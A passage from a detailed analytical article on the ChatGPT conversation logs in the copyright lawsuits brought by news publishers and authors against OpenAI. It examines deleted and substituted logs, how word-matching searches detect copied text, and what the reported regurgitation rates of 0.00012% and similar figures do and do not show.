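If 10% of conversations are missing and copying was ten times as common in them as in the rest, the overall rate would be 1.9 times the measured rate. With a missing share of 8.7%, which the publishers' separate figures support, it would be about 1.8 times. For the overall rate to reach 0.001%, or one conversation in 100,000, copying would need to have been more than 70 times as common in the missing 10% as in the rest.

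So the substitutions could plausibly have halved the count, but they could have hidden a high rate of copying only if OpenAI had replaced a very unusual set of conversations. We can infer this because the replaced conversations are a known and fairly small part of the sample. The deletions could still be unlawful, and a judge could penalise OpenAI for them even if they hardly changed the rate.

### Too few retrieval conversations

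The publishers also say that the deletions and substitutions left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web. Their expert estimated how many remain, but his figure and much of his reasoning are redacted, so the public can't tell how large the shortage is or whether it comes mainly from the processing error.

The publishers say the 78 million and 10 million earlier conversations from Project Giraffe contain no retrieval data. The sample is their only source of conversations with retrieval data, apart from some further material that OpenAI produced on 28 May 2026.

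A shortage of retrieval conversations in the sample would weaken the publishers' evidence that ChatGPT copies from articles it has just fetched. It would matter less to OpenAI's defence of training, because a passage copied from a web page is not evidence that the model memorised it. But OpenAI's rate of 0.00012% covers every conversation in the sample, whatever the origin of the text. The shortage would therefore make that rate too low if ChatGPT repeats long passages more often when it has fetched the article.

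Knowing how many retrieval conversations OpenAI replaced, and the reproduction rate among those that remain, would help settle this. An expert could then give the remaining retrieval conversations more weight, which would correct for the shortage if they are typical of the ones replaced.

### Conversations deleted before the sample existed

Judge Wang had been worried about earlier deletions since a hearing on 22 January 2025. She asked OpenAI to imagine a user who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, then heard about the lawsuit and asked for all of those searches to be deleted. Such a user could delete a chat from 2023 long after having it. In her *Order* (2025) of 16 May, Wang observed that OpenAI was implicitly assuming that deleted and retained logs were alike. OpenAI's letter had not addressed her example, and she told the parties to propose a way to test the assumption.

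OpenAI had argued that the publishers had "never even attempted" to show that the retained logs were unrepresentative. This was true but somewhat unfair, since the publishers did not yet have a sample to study in May 2025. OpenAI also denied deleting conversations because of the litigation. That bears on its motives, but users' choices could still bias the surviving logs even if OpenAI only followed their instructions.

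At a hearing on 27 May, OpenAI suggested comparing the two kinds of logs, and Judge Wang agreed. Its proposed order of June described how the comparison might work:

- OpenAI would draw a test sample of five million rows, each with a user's prompts and ChatGPT's answers, from US consumer logs of 14 April to 14 May 2025. These would include deleted and temporary chats.
- It would draw a control sample of another five million rows from the same logs, leaving out deleted and temporary chats.
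- It would search the prompts in both samples for the names and web domains of the publishers and for "paywall" or "pay wall".
- It would give the publishers a table of hits for each term, and the two sides would argue over whether any difference was material.

The publishers objected that the plan would not produce statistically reliable results (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI chat sampling plan not statistically reliable, news outlets tell US court*). One weakness is that the test sample would mix deleted chats with many retained ones, which would dilute any difference. If a tenth of all chats were deleted or temporary, and these mentioned newspapers twice as often as the rest, the test sample would have only 10% more hits than the control. Comparing deleted chats directly with retained ones would show the twofold difference.

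The search terms are also a rough measure. OpenAI planned to search only the prompts, so the search would find users who typed the name of a newspaper but not answers that reproduced an article. It would also miss users who asked for a story by its headline without naming the paper. The logs would come from the spring of 2025, at least four months after the period covered by the 20 million sample, and people may have been using ChatGPT differently by then.

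OpenAI carried out a comparison using its 30-day tables. The result is probably the most useful evidence about whether deletion hid copying. The publishers describe it in their motion, but the entire description is redacted in the public version.

Belanger reports that the publishers also publicly accused OpenAI of destroying about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued. They said OpenAI had removed the relevant data at a "disproportionately higher rate" and pointed to two spikes in mass deletion. OpenAI attributed the spikes to technical issues. It responded to the one-third claim by saying that there had been unusually few conversations shortly before New Year's Day 2024, an explanation the publishers called "an irrelevant non-sequitur".

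OpenAI's answer could make sense if the percentage compared deletions of older chats with the number of new chats, because having few new chats would make it high even if people deleted no more than usual. But a quiet holiday period would not explain why people deleted an unusually large share of the chats they had during it. Either way, a figure for one month is a poor guide to two years.

The formula for the corrected rate gives no useful limit for conversations deleted before the publishers made their selection. It requires the share of conversations that are missing and the rate at which they reproduced articles, and neither number is public. OpenAI has told the publishers what share of all conversations it deleted up to March 2025, but that figure is also redacted. The reproduction rate is harder to establish because, according to the publishers, OpenAI says it can't restore the deleted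 text.

The estimated rate for all conversations depends almost entirely on a guess about how often the missing ones reproduced articles. As an illustration, if a third of all conversations were missing and had reproduced articles ten times as often as the surviving ones, the overall rate would be 0.00048% instead of 0.00012%. It would be about 0.004% if they had done so a hundred times as often, and 0.0001% if they had done so half as often.

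The early conversations from Project Giraffe might narrow the range. Some of the copies OpenAI's staff made may have survived after users deleted the originals. An expert could compare the rate of verbatim reproduction in this set with the rate in the 20 million sample for the same months. A large difference would suggest that deletion affected the rate, although it might also result from how the staff chose the conversations.

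### The request to exclude the sample

The publishers want the court to prohibit OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. They would still use the sample themselves to show how ChatGPT works and what it does with their articles, but not as a representative set. They also ask the court to:

- find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of their articles
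- prohibit OpenAI from arguing otherwise
- instruct the jury accordingly
- award them lawyers' and experts' fees

As an alternative basis for these penalties, they accuse OpenAI of deleting logs to keep them out of the case, and they want the judge to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs.

The motion relies mainly on Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. If a party disobeys a discovery order, a judge can exclude its evidence or treat disputed facts as established. If a party loses electronic records and the loss harms the other side, the judge may do no more than is necessary to cure the harm. The judge may presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The publishers infer that intent from OpenAI's denials that it could search its logs.

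Excluding the sample would remove the 24 instances and the rate of 0.00012% from OpenAI's case, though it could still cite its own experiments with the models. The publishers' uncertainty about the missing conversations supports that request fairly well, but gives much less support to a finding of systematic regurgitation. OpenAI says in its summary judgment brief in the news cases, *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that the publishers' own experts also found very low rates. A finding of widespread copying would therefore have to rest largely on logs that nobody can now read. OpenAI calls the motion an "end run around proving their case". The publishers answer that OpenAI should not benefit from the absence of evidence it was supposed to keep.

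Bloomberg Law reported that Judge Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March 2026. The July motion was still pending on 4 September, when OpenAI relied on the sample to request summary judgment. As of late November, OpenAI's web page of updates on the lawsuit listed no decision on sanctions, though it listed a 6 October order about a study that the plaintiffs withdrew.

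## How the conversations were searched and what counted as a match

The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million articles, and the 20 million ChatGPT conversations contain at least 95 million outputs, or single answers, according to OpenAI's brief in the authors' cases. Checking every article against every answer would take about a quadrillion comparisons, so search programs split the articles into short runs of words and look for the same runs in the answers. The number of copies they find depends heavily on the settings, and OpenAI has disclosed almost none of the settings behind its count of 24.

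### How a word-matching search works

The n-gram matching that OpenAI proposed in October 2025 looks for shared runs of *n* consecutive words. It usually has six steps:

1. Collect the text of each article and remove everything else on the page, such as menus and advertisements.
2. Normalise the articles and the answers in the same way, usually by putting everything in lower case and deleting punctuation, so that a different style of quotation mark doesn't hide a match.
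3. List every overlapping run of *n* words in the articles and store the runs in an index that shows which articles contain them.
4. Look up every run of *n* words from ChatGPT's answers in the index, and join neighbouring hits into longer shared passages.
5. Discard any shared passage below the match threshold, the minimum number of shared words that the expert has decided to treat as a copy.
6. Read the remaining hits and discard those that are not really copies of the article.

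Suppose an article contains the sentence "Inspectors found rust in both engines, so the ferry stopped running on Tuesday." ChatGPT tells a user: "Officials say inspectors found rust in both engines, so the boat stopped running on Tuesday." The article's sentence has 13 words. A text of *L* words contains *L* − *n* + 1 runs of *n* words, so if *n* is five, the index has nine runs from this sentence:

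| Five-word run in the article | In ChatGPT's answer? |
|---|---|
| inspectors found rust in both | yes |
| found rust in both engines | yes |
| rust in both engines so | yes |
| in both engines so the | yes |
| both engines so the ferry | no |
| engines so the ferry stopped | no |
| so the ferry stopped running | no |
| the ferry stopped running on | no |
| ferry stopped running on tuesday | no |

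The four hits overlap, so the program joins them into one shared passage of eight words, from "inspectors" to "the". The other five runs all contain "ferry", which ChatGPT changed to "boat". The last four words of the two sentences are also identical, but they are too few to make a five-word run. This answer is a match if the threshold is eight words but not if it is nine, even though it has 12 of the 13 words in the article's sentence in the same order.

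Reading the hits by hand removes false positives, but nobody reads the millions of answers that the program didn't flag, so the count can still be too low. To find out how many copies a program misses, an expert can plant known copies in the logs, some with altered words, and see how many it finds.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its search

In its brief against the publishers, OpenAI describes the search in one sentence, saying that its expert "searched for Asserted Works" in the 20 million conversations and found the 24 instances. OpenAI identifies the person who ran the search only as "OpenAI's expert", although on the next page it names Avi Goldfarb, the economist who studied the publishers' web traffic for it.

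OpenAI repeated the figure on 23 October 2026, when it opposed the publishers' own motion. The full version of that brief is under seal. A summary of the filing, PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), gives no further details of the method, and the expert's report does not appear to be public. The publishers presumably know how he worked, since the two sides' experts have responded to each other's reports. Outsiders do not know:

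- his match threshold
- whether he counted passages in which ChatGPT had changed a few words
- how many of the 10.8 million articles he searched for
- whether an "instance" is a passage, an answer or a whole conversation
- what he did with text that users had pasted in or that ChatGPT had fetched from the web
- how many hits he discarded after reading them, and why

The publishers' searches are not much easier for the public to examine. The publishers' sanctions motion cites a report by one of their experts, Tom Goldstein, but redactions hide most of the findings the motion takes from it.

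In its brief in the authors' cases, OpenAI says its expert looked for "verbatim or near-verbatim" text from their books, but in its brief in the news cases it says only "verbatim". Both briefs rely on the same statement of facts, so the difference may just be loose wording. But if the expert applied a stricter rule to news, the 24 instances exclude any passage in which ChatGPT changed a word or two.

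The phrase "searched for Asserted Works" is also ambiguous. He may have searched for all 10.8 million articles, or only for the 6.3 million that the publishers' experts say are in the training data. Or he may have used a sample, as he did in separate experiments that tested the models with prompts on 710 randomly selected articles and then on 19. If he searched for only some of the articles, a search for all of them would probably have found more than the 24 instances.

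The definition of "instance" matters because the total is only 24. Someone who asks ChatGPT three times for the next part of an article gets three answers in one conversation, and each answer might contain several copied passages. If the expert counted answers, that person could account for an eighth of the total. In the authors' cases, OpenAI refers to "instances containing" copied text, which suggests that it counted answers with at least one copied passage, but it does not define "instance" for news.

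### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold produces many false positives. For example, reporters often use the phrase "according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke on condition of anonymity", which is 14 words long. A ten-word threshold would flag every answer that contained this phrase, even if it copied nothing from a particular article. A high threshold excludes stock phrases but misses short copies. Many newspaper sentences have between 20 and 30 words, so a threshold of 30 would miss most answers that repeated only one sentence.

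OpenAI's search for books shows how much the minimum match length can matter. It found 14 instances, but 12 were 32 words or shorter, so the expert would have found only two if he had required at least 33 words. OpenAI has not published a similar breakdown for the 24 news instances. If most of them are also short, a slightly higher minimum might have removed nearly all of them, and a slightly lower one might have added many more, though some would be stock phrases.

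The publishers also had to choose thresholds. To win their own motion, they need to show that the companies copied particular articles, and PPC Land reports that they use two different rules. The Times and the Daily News plaintiffs seek judgment on an article only if at least 80% of its three-word runs appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They remove quoted material before comparing the texts.

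Ziff Davis treats an article as an exact match if at least 95% of its words appear in the copy. It treats the copy as a revised version if at least 80% of the article's words appear in it and the Jaccard similarity of the two texts is above 50%. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either.

The ferry answer would fail the Times's rule but pass Ziff Davis's rule for revised versions. Only eight of the 11 three-word runs in the article's sentence (73%) appear in the answer, and the longest shared run is eight words, half the length the Times requires. But the answer contains 12 of the 13 words in the article's sentence (92%). The two sentences share 12 of their 16 different words, so their Jaccard similarity is 75%.

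These rules would need some changes to suit chat logs, because they compare one complete article with another. An answer that repeats three paragraphs of a long investigation contains much less than 80% of it. A search for copied passages in conversations needs a rule based on the length of the shared passage, such as the Times's run of 16 words. The authors' expert required 30 words in the Copilot search.

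### Altered words and masked names

A search for exact runs can miss even a long copy. Suppose ChatGPT repeats 300 words of an article but changes every twentieth word. The answer has 95% of the original wording, but the longest shared run is 19 words, so a search with a threshold of 20 finds nothing. Fuzzy matching solves this by allowing for small differences. OpenAI developed a version of this technique, "fuzzy deduplication", to remove near-identical passages from GPT-3's training data. In the May 2025 declaration that the News Plaintiffs quote, Vincent Monaco named fuzzy searches as one way to find similar strings of words in the conversations.

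OpenAI says that two-thirds of the Times articles in the case appeared before 1981. If the searchable text of these articles comes from scans of the printed pages, uncorrected scanning errors will break up exact matches.

De-identification can also hide copies. News articles contain many names, which OpenAI's software masks in the conversations. If ChatGPT repeated a 40-word sentence with a mayor's name in the middle, masking the name would leave two shared runs of about 19 words each. A search for shared runs of at least 30 words would then miss the sentence.

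An expert can get around this by letting a mask match any word, or by searching the conversations before the software masks them. OpenAI says its expert searched the logs "produced in this case", which suggests that he used a redacted version. OpenAI doesn't say which version he used or whether he accounted for the masks.

### Text from users, other publications and the web

People often paste an article into ChatGPT and ask for a translation, a list of key points or a corrected version. If ChatGPT quotes the article in its reply, the program will find a match even though the user supplied the words. Counting these matches overstates how much the model reproduces from its training data. But discarding every conversation in which a user pasted part of an article would miss cases where the user supplied the opening and ChatGPT continued it. It is more accurate to remove only the words the user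 supplied and check whether the rest still reaches the threshold.

OpenAI's brief suggests that this could affect many of the instances. Its expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 alleged regurgitations that the two sides reported. The source would be obvious to anyone who had pasted in part of an article or asked for it by title, but OpenAI doesn't say in how many of the 63 cases the user had done either.

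Some text in an article doesn't belong to the newspaper. Reporters quote speeches, press releases and court rulings, and ChatGPT may have taken the same quotation from the original document. Many newspapers also print stories from agencies such as the Associated Press, which sell each story to multiple papers. If the expert's article texts include this material, a ChatGPT answer that repeats it will look like a copy of the newspaper's own work.

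He could deal with this by discarding every passage that also appears on other websites, but he would lose real copies too. According to OpenAI, a model may memorize an excerpt from a news article if the excerpt appears hundreds of times in different sources. So the sentences ChatGPT is most likely to repeat are often ones that other websites have quoted, and a newspaper doesn't lose its copyright in a sentence when many people quote it.

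Duplicates can raise the count. If two of the Daily News plaintiffs' papers ran the same article, one passage in ChatGPT's answer would match two Asserted Works. The expert would have to decide whether to count this as one instance or two, and would face the same decision if a user asked ChatGPT to try again and it repeated the passage.

Text that ChatGPT retrieves from the web is harder to classify. OpenAI uses "regurgitation" for cases where a model completes a passage it memorized in training, so its expert may have left out matches that came from retrieved pages. Leaving them out would also fit OpenAI's October brief, in which, PayAuthors reports, the company accuses the publishers of confusing training with web browsing. If the expert did leave them out, the count of 24 covers only memorized text and doesn't show how often ChatGPT copies from pages it retrieves.

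Even if the expert included retrieved text, he may have found very few matches. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT browses the web, the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in its answer. OpenAI does not state the limit in its brief. If the limit is lower than the expert's threshold, ChatGPT could draw on the publishers' articles in thousands of answers without producing a match.

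OpenAI's filter could have a similar effect on memorized text. As ChatGPT generates an answer, the filter checks it against an index of passages the models seemed especially likely to repeat. The index is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports a passage it doesn't contain but never misses one it does. If OpenAI's filter stops ChatGPT after 20 copied words, the log will contain a 20-word fragment, and a search with a 30-word threshold will miss it. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how many copied words trigger the filter, so it is unclear how often this happens.

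### The 29-word and 43-word passages

OpenAI says that "the longest identified verbatim regurgitations" were 29 and 43 words long. These probably come from the publishers' searches rather than from the 24 reproductions.

The order of the paragraphs that OpenAI cites from its statement of facts suggests that the 29-word passage was the longest that CIR's expert found and the 43-word passage was the longest that Ziff Davis's expert found. Paragraph 219 covers the search by OpenAI's own expert. Paragraphs 220, 221 and 222 cover the searches for the Times and the Daily News plaintiffs, The Intercept and CIR, and OpenAI cites paragraph 223 for the 29-word passage. Paragraph 224 covers the search for Ziff Davis, and the 43-word passage is in paragraph 225. If the two passages came from different searches, that would also explain why OpenAI gives two lengths for "the longest" passages.

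If this is right, OpenAI has not disclosed the length of any of its 24 passages or of the longest passage in the Times's search, and some of the 24 could be longer than 43 words. If OpenAI's sentence instead covers every search, as its wording suggests, then none of the 24 is longer than 43 words, which is about two newspaper sentences. In both cases, the threshold that OpenAI's expert used can't be determined from either length.

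### Why the publishers object to counting verbatim text

The publishers' main complaint is that people can use ChatGPT instead of reading their articles. According to Axios, the Times argues that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its work on a large scale to build commercial substitutes for it. A detailed summary can replace an article for some readers without repeating any of its sentences.

PPC Land reports that the publishers' brief lists Article Reader, a custom version of ChatGPT that summarises paywalled articles when a user supplies the web address. If its summaries never copied the articles' wording, people could use it every day without adding to the count of 24 verbatim reproductions.

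The publishers made a similar argument before seeing the logs. In a letter to Magistrate Judge Wang on 12 November 2025, the News Plaintiffs (2025) denied having conceded that almost all the conversations were irrelevant. They said OpenAI's own research suggested that 14% to 24% of ChatGPT users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes. They called this "the very type of content News Plaintiffs publish".

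That range shows that the publishers' idea of relevant use covers much more than copied sentences. But it measures what people ask about, not whether ChatGPT used the publishers' work to answer them. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe may never have considered looking in the Times. Even if an expert counted all the summaries, the parties would still disagree about whether summaries matter legally.

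Counting paraphrases would also be difficult. A program can convert each passage into numbers that represent its meaning and then look for answers with similar numbers. This would find paraphrases, but it would also match two independent reports of the same event. For example, a ChatGPT answer saying that rust has stopped a ferry could have come from the local newspaper, a rival paper or the ferry company's website. To attribute the answer to one newspaper, an expert would need further evidence, such as a detail that only its article reported or a record that ChatGPT had fetched the page.

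## From 24 matches to a rate of 0.00012 percent

OpenAI's rate of 0.00012% is 24 divided by 20,000,000. That is 1.2 instances per million conversations, or about one in every 833,333. Reading the figure as 0.00012, without the percent sign, would make the rate a hundred times too high.

The 0.00012% figure is the share of conversations that contain copied text only if each of the 24 instances comes from a different conversation. If they came from 15 conversations, for example, the share would be 0.000075%.

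The 20 million is also a round number, and Judge Wang based her calculation of the redactions on 15.4 million logs. If OpenAI's expert searched only 15.4 million, the rate would be 0.00016%.

### The chance error in a count of 24

Another random sample of 20 million conversations might have contained 19 or 30 instances. A confidence interval indicates how far off the result could be because of this random variation.

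For counts of rare events, statisticians usually use the Poisson distribution. It assumes that the events happen independently of each other. If samples of this size contain λ instances on average, the probability of finding exactly *k* in one of them is:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

Nobody knows λ for the ChatGPT logs, so the estimate is a range, from the lowest to the highest average that fits reasonably well with a count of 24. If the average were 15.4, a sample would contain 24 or more instances only 2.5% of the time. If it were 35.7, a sample would contain 24 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval is therefore 15.4 to 35.7. A rougher method gives almost the same range. The square root of 24 is about 4.9, and adding and subtracting twice that from 24 gives about 14 to 34.

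Dividing both limits by 20 million gives a rate between about 0.00008% and 0.00018%, or between one instance in 1.3 million conversations and one in 560,000. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could therefore be about a third lower than OpenAI's figure or about 50% higher. At the same rate, the 120 million conversations that the publishers originally wanted would have contained about 144 instances, narrowing the interval to between 0.00010% and 0.00014%.

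The instances may not be independent, since someone who persuades ChatGPT to print one passage will often ask for another. If the 24 came from 12 users who each obtained two, the sample would contain only 12 independent events, and the interval would widen to between 0.00006% and 0.00021%. OpenAI doesn't say in its brief how many users the 24 instances involve.

The interval also rests on the assumptions that the sample was random and that the expert found every copy in it. Missing logs or missed matches could put the true rate outside the interval.

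### Conversations, answers and requests for news

OpenAI divides by the number of conversations, but the same logs contain 95 million answers, an average of nearly five per conversation. Dividing 24 by 95 million gives 0.000025%, or about one instance in four million answers.

OpenAI could therefore have reported a rate almost five times lower, but it divided by conversations in both briefs.

Leaving out conversations that had almost no chance of reproducing a newspaper article would change the rate much more. People use ChatGPT to write computer code, plan holidays and practise languages, and every such conversation lowers the rate. If twice as many programmers used ChatGPT and nothing else changed, the rate would fall even though the number of copied passages stayed the same.

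Calculating a rate for news requires knowing how many of the 20 million conversations included a request for news. The closest figure in the case is the publishers' claim that 14% to 24% of users look for the kind of information they publish. That category is much broader than news, and a share of users is not the same as a share of conversations, but the range can serve as a rough upper limit. The table below also includes a narrower estimate, which assumes, purely for illustration, that 2% of conversations included such a request.

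| What the 24 instances are divided by | Number in the sample | Rate | One instance in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 95 million | 0.000025% | 4 million |
| Conversations | 20 million | 0.00012% | 833,000 |
| Conversations seeking information, if 24% | 4.8 million | 0.0005% | 200,000 |
| Conversations seeking information, if 14% | 2.8 million | 0.0009% | 117,000 |
| Conversations seeking news, if 2% | 400,000 | 0.006% | 17,000 |
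| Conversations relevant to the claims, high estimate | 1,200 | 2% | 50 |
| Conversations relevant to the claims, low estimate | 200 | 12% | 8 |

The rows below "Conversations" assume that all 24 instances came from the type of conversation listed. If, for example, some came from people who had pasted in an article to proofread, the rates for news would be lower.

The last two rows use the publishers' estimate of how many conversations in the sample would be relevant to their claims. By that estimate, ChatGPT copied an article in 2% to 12% of the relevant conversations. These percentages are weak evidence because the publishers made the estimate before seeing the sample, and because the result depends on what they meant by "relevant". If they meant only conversations in which ChatGPT copied an article, for example, the rate would be 100% by definition.

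The right number to divide by depends on what the rate is supposed to measure. OpenAI argues that people do not use ChatGPT to obtain copies of old articles. The share of all conversations is a reasonable measure of that, but a poor measure of how well OpenAI's safeguards work. Measuring the safeguards would require a count of the users who asked for an article's text, including those ChatGPT refused. If 50,000 people asked and 24 succeeded, the safeguards failed about 0.05% of the time, but if only 500 asked, they failed almost 5% of the time. OpenAI's brief does not include a count of such requests.

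The rate can also be calculated per article. If each of the 24 instances involved a different article, then ChatGPT's responses in these conversations reproduced part of one in every 450,000 of the 10.8 million Asserted Works. The publishers have a financial reason to count this way. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss, should apply to each article separately. OpenAI disputes this.

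### The rates found by the publishers' experts

In its brief against the publishers, OpenAI says their experts found "similarly minute regurgitation rates". It lists four rates but not the numbers of instances or conversations used to calculate them. The table shows how many instances each rate would imply in the sample of 20 million conversations and in the larger set of 108 million, which includes the earlier logs from Project Giraffe.

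| Publisher | Rate reported by OpenAI | Instances implied in 20 million | Instances implied in 108 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times and Daily News | 0.00011% | 22 | 119 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 | 22 |
| CIR | 0.000008% | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 | 2.2 |

A rate of 0.000002% implies 0.4 instances in 20 million conversations, but the number of instances must be whole. Rounding doesn't explain the fraction, because any rate that rounds to 0.000002% would imply between 0.3 and 0.5 instances. CIR's rate has the same problem, since it implies between 1.5 and 1.7. These two experts must therefore have divided by a number other than 20 million.

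The experts probably divided by the 108 million conversations. Nine instances in 108 million would round to CIR's rate, and two would round to The Intercept's. OpenAI says in the authors' cases that the plaintiffs there reviewed a "larger, overlapping sample" of 108 million logs, so the plaintiffs' side was working with the larger set. But the experts could instead have divided by the 95 million answers in the smaller sample, since eight instances for CIR and two for The Intercept would then round to the same rates.

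The rate for the Times and the Daily News was almost certainly calculated from a different set of conversations. In 108 million conversations, it would mean about 119 instances, but OpenAI says the opening reports of all the experts, including its own, identified only 68. In 20 million, it would mean exactly 22. Ziff Davis's rate is consistent with either set.

The four rates may not be directly comparable, so before relying on them it is worth checking paragraphs 220 to 222 and 224 of OpenAI's statement of facts for the counts and the number of conversations searched.

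The different bases also make OpenAI's total of 68 instances in 108 million conversations hard to interpret. That is a rate of 0.00006%, half what OpenAI's expert found in the smaller sample. This is surprising because 88 million of those conversations predate OpenAI's filter and would be expected to contain more copying. A likely explanation is that not every expert searched all 108 million. If the expert for the Times and the Daily News searched only 20 million, nobody may have looked for most of the Asserted Works in the earlier logs. Dividing by 108 million would then make the rate too low.

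The lowest of the four rates is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT copies news because it apparently covers only articles from The Intercept, whereas OpenAI's expert searched for articles from all the publishers. If each of the publishers' experts searched only for their own clients' work, the fairest comparison with OpenAI's 0.00012% is the sum of their four rates, 0.00014%. The sum is approximate because the experts seem to have used different sets of conversations.

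The Intercept's rate is also very uncertain. If it is based on two instances, the 95% interval for the count runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the upper limit is thirty times the lower one.

The two largest counts, 24 and 22, are close, but how well they confirm each other depends on how many passages both experts found, and OpenAI's brief doesn't include that number. Suppose both experts searched the same conversations and had 20 passages in common. OpenAI's expert would then have found 20 of the other expert's 22, or 91%. If he found the same share of all the passages, his 24 would imply a total of about 26. If they had only 11 in common, he would have found half of the other expert's passages, and the same calculation would give a total of about 48.

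Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The method assumes that the two searches miss different things. But two programs that look for long runs of identical words will tend to miss the same altered passages, so even an estimate of 48 could be too low.

If Ziff Davis's expert found four instances, the five counts add up to about 61, fewer than the total of 68 even if no two experts found the same passage. If that expert found 22 in the larger set, the counts add up to about 79, which leaves room for about 11 duplicates. The second possibility fits the total better, but some of the 68 may come from searches that the four rates don't cover.

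### What the rate means for billions of conversations

At 0.00012%, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 instances. With the chance error, the range is roughly 770 to 1,800.

OpenAI has kept tens of billions of conversations. If the archive holds 20 billion, it is a thousand times the size of the sample and, at the same rate, would contain about 24,000 instances. Sampling chance alone means the number could be anywhere from about 15,000 to 36,000. If the archive holds 50 billion, the estimate is 60,000.

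These projections assume that the rate in the sample applies to the whole archive, although the sample ends in November 2024 and newer models may copy more or less often. They also leave out deleted conversations.

For an individual user, these reproductions are rare. Someone who had ten conversations with ChatGPT every day would wait an average of about 228 years to receive one. But the publishers are suing over the use of their work across the whole service, and 24,000 copied passages could reasonably count as many. A low rate per conversation can still produce a large total because ChatGPT has so many conversations.

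The number of instances also doesn't measure how much text ChatGPT copied. If each of the 24,000 passages were 40 words long, they would total 960,000 words, as much text as 1,200 news articles of 800 words each. But no user would have received a whole article, and a reader who wanted one would still have had to find it elsewhere. A smaller number of much longer passages could do more to replace the originals.

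## Counts from other logs: books in ChatGPT and news in Copilot

OpenAI's expert also searched the 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the 212 books in the authors' cases. The authors' side searched a larger set of ChatGPT conversations, and experts for the authors and the publishers searched 8.2 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. The rates from these searches range from 0.00003% to 0.7%. Most of the variation comes from differences in what the experts searched and what they counted, but some of the comparisons still help in judging the count of 24 verbatim reproductions.

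### Books in the 20 million sample

Twelve of the expert's 14 book instances were 32 words or shorter. OpenAI (2026) gives the lengths of the other two as 67 and 122 words. The longest is almost three times as long as the 43-word passage that OpenAI mentions in the news cases. OpenAI also says the authors admit that ChatGPT does not give users "even excerpts" of their books, which is hard to reconcile with the 122-word passage in its own expert's results.

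OpenAI adds that none of the 14 passages was more than 0.017% of a book. That looks like a mistake, because 122 words would be 0.017% of a book of about 718,000 words, and *A Game of Thrones*, a long novel, has about 306,000 by OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI may have meant 0.17%, which would fit a novel of 72,000 words. The error wouldn't change the count, but it is a reason to check the statement of facts behind the brief.

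The difference between 14 instances for books and 24 for news could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were equal, two counts would still differ by this much about one time in seven. But the expert searched for much more text from news than from books. Assuming an average of 100,000 words per book and 800 per article, the books contain about 21 million words and the 10.8 million articles about 8.6 billion. Per word of original text, ChatGPT repeated the books roughly 240 times as often as the articles.

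This fits OpenAI's account of memorization as a result of repetition in the training data, since other websites quote bestselling novels more often than a newspaper report from 1950. The result also shows that the expert's method could find copied passages in these logs, so a failed search is probably not why the news count is low. It can't show whether the sample is representative, because both searches would have missed any conversations left out of the sample.

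### The authors' count in 108 million conversations

According to OpenAI, the authors' side found 31 instances in 108 million ChatGPT conversations, a rate of 0.00003%. OpenAI does not say which conversations these are, but they are almost certainly the 20 million-conversation sample plus the 88 million earlier conversations that Bloomberg Law reported on.

The publishers also had access to the earlier conversations. Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al* notes that the judge ordered OpenAI to produce them in response to requests from news organizations and authors. The experts for CIR and The Intercept probably searched them, judging by their rates. OpenAI's brief against the publishers gives no separate result for any search of them by the expert for the Times and the Daily News plaintiffs.

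Books are therefore the best public evidence of how often ChatGPT copied before OpenAI introduced its output filter. The authors' rate is less than half of the 0.00007% that OpenAI's expert found, even though most of their logs predate the filter. A stricter match threshold might explain the lower rate. The authors' expert, Shawn Shan, required 30 matching words in the Copilot logs. If the authors' side did the same for ChatGPT, it would have ignored some of the short passages that OpenAI's expert counted.

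OpenAI hasn't published the exact lengths of the 12 shorter passages, so anywhere from two to all 14 of its instances could meet a 30-word minimum. If the authors' side found every one that did, its 31 instances would divide as follows:

| Instances in the 20 million sample | Rate in the sample | Instances in the earlier 88 million | Rate in the earlier logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.00007% | 17 | 0.00002% |
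| 2 | 0.00001% | 29 | 0.00003% |

In the first case, ChatGPT copied books less than a third as often in the earlier conversations. In the second, it copied them about three times as often. The public figures are consistent with either case, so they don't show what effect the filter had.

They do suggest that long copied passages were rare even without it. In both cases, the rate in the earlier logs was one instance in three to five million conversations. ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained partly on books from Library Genesis, a pirate website. OpenAI says it did not use material from that site for the later models in the case. GPT-3.5 was probably the ChatGPT model most likely to recite these authors' novels.

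This is fairly good evidence for OpenAI, but the earlier conversations may not be typical, and OpenAI may already have trained some of these models to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

The authors' own account of the search is not public. Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026) has a section arguing that the models reproduce the authors' material "to End Users", but it is almost entirely redacted. The authors seek judgment on 194 works, while OpenAI and Microsoft refer to 212. OpenAI doesn't say which of these works the authors' side looked for in the 108 million conversations.

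### Books in the Copilot logs

Microsoft (2026) says Shan found no text in the Copilot logs copied from 202 of the 212 books, so all 24 responses he identified involved the other ten. As with ChatGPT, the copying seems to involve a few works, probably the most widely quoted.

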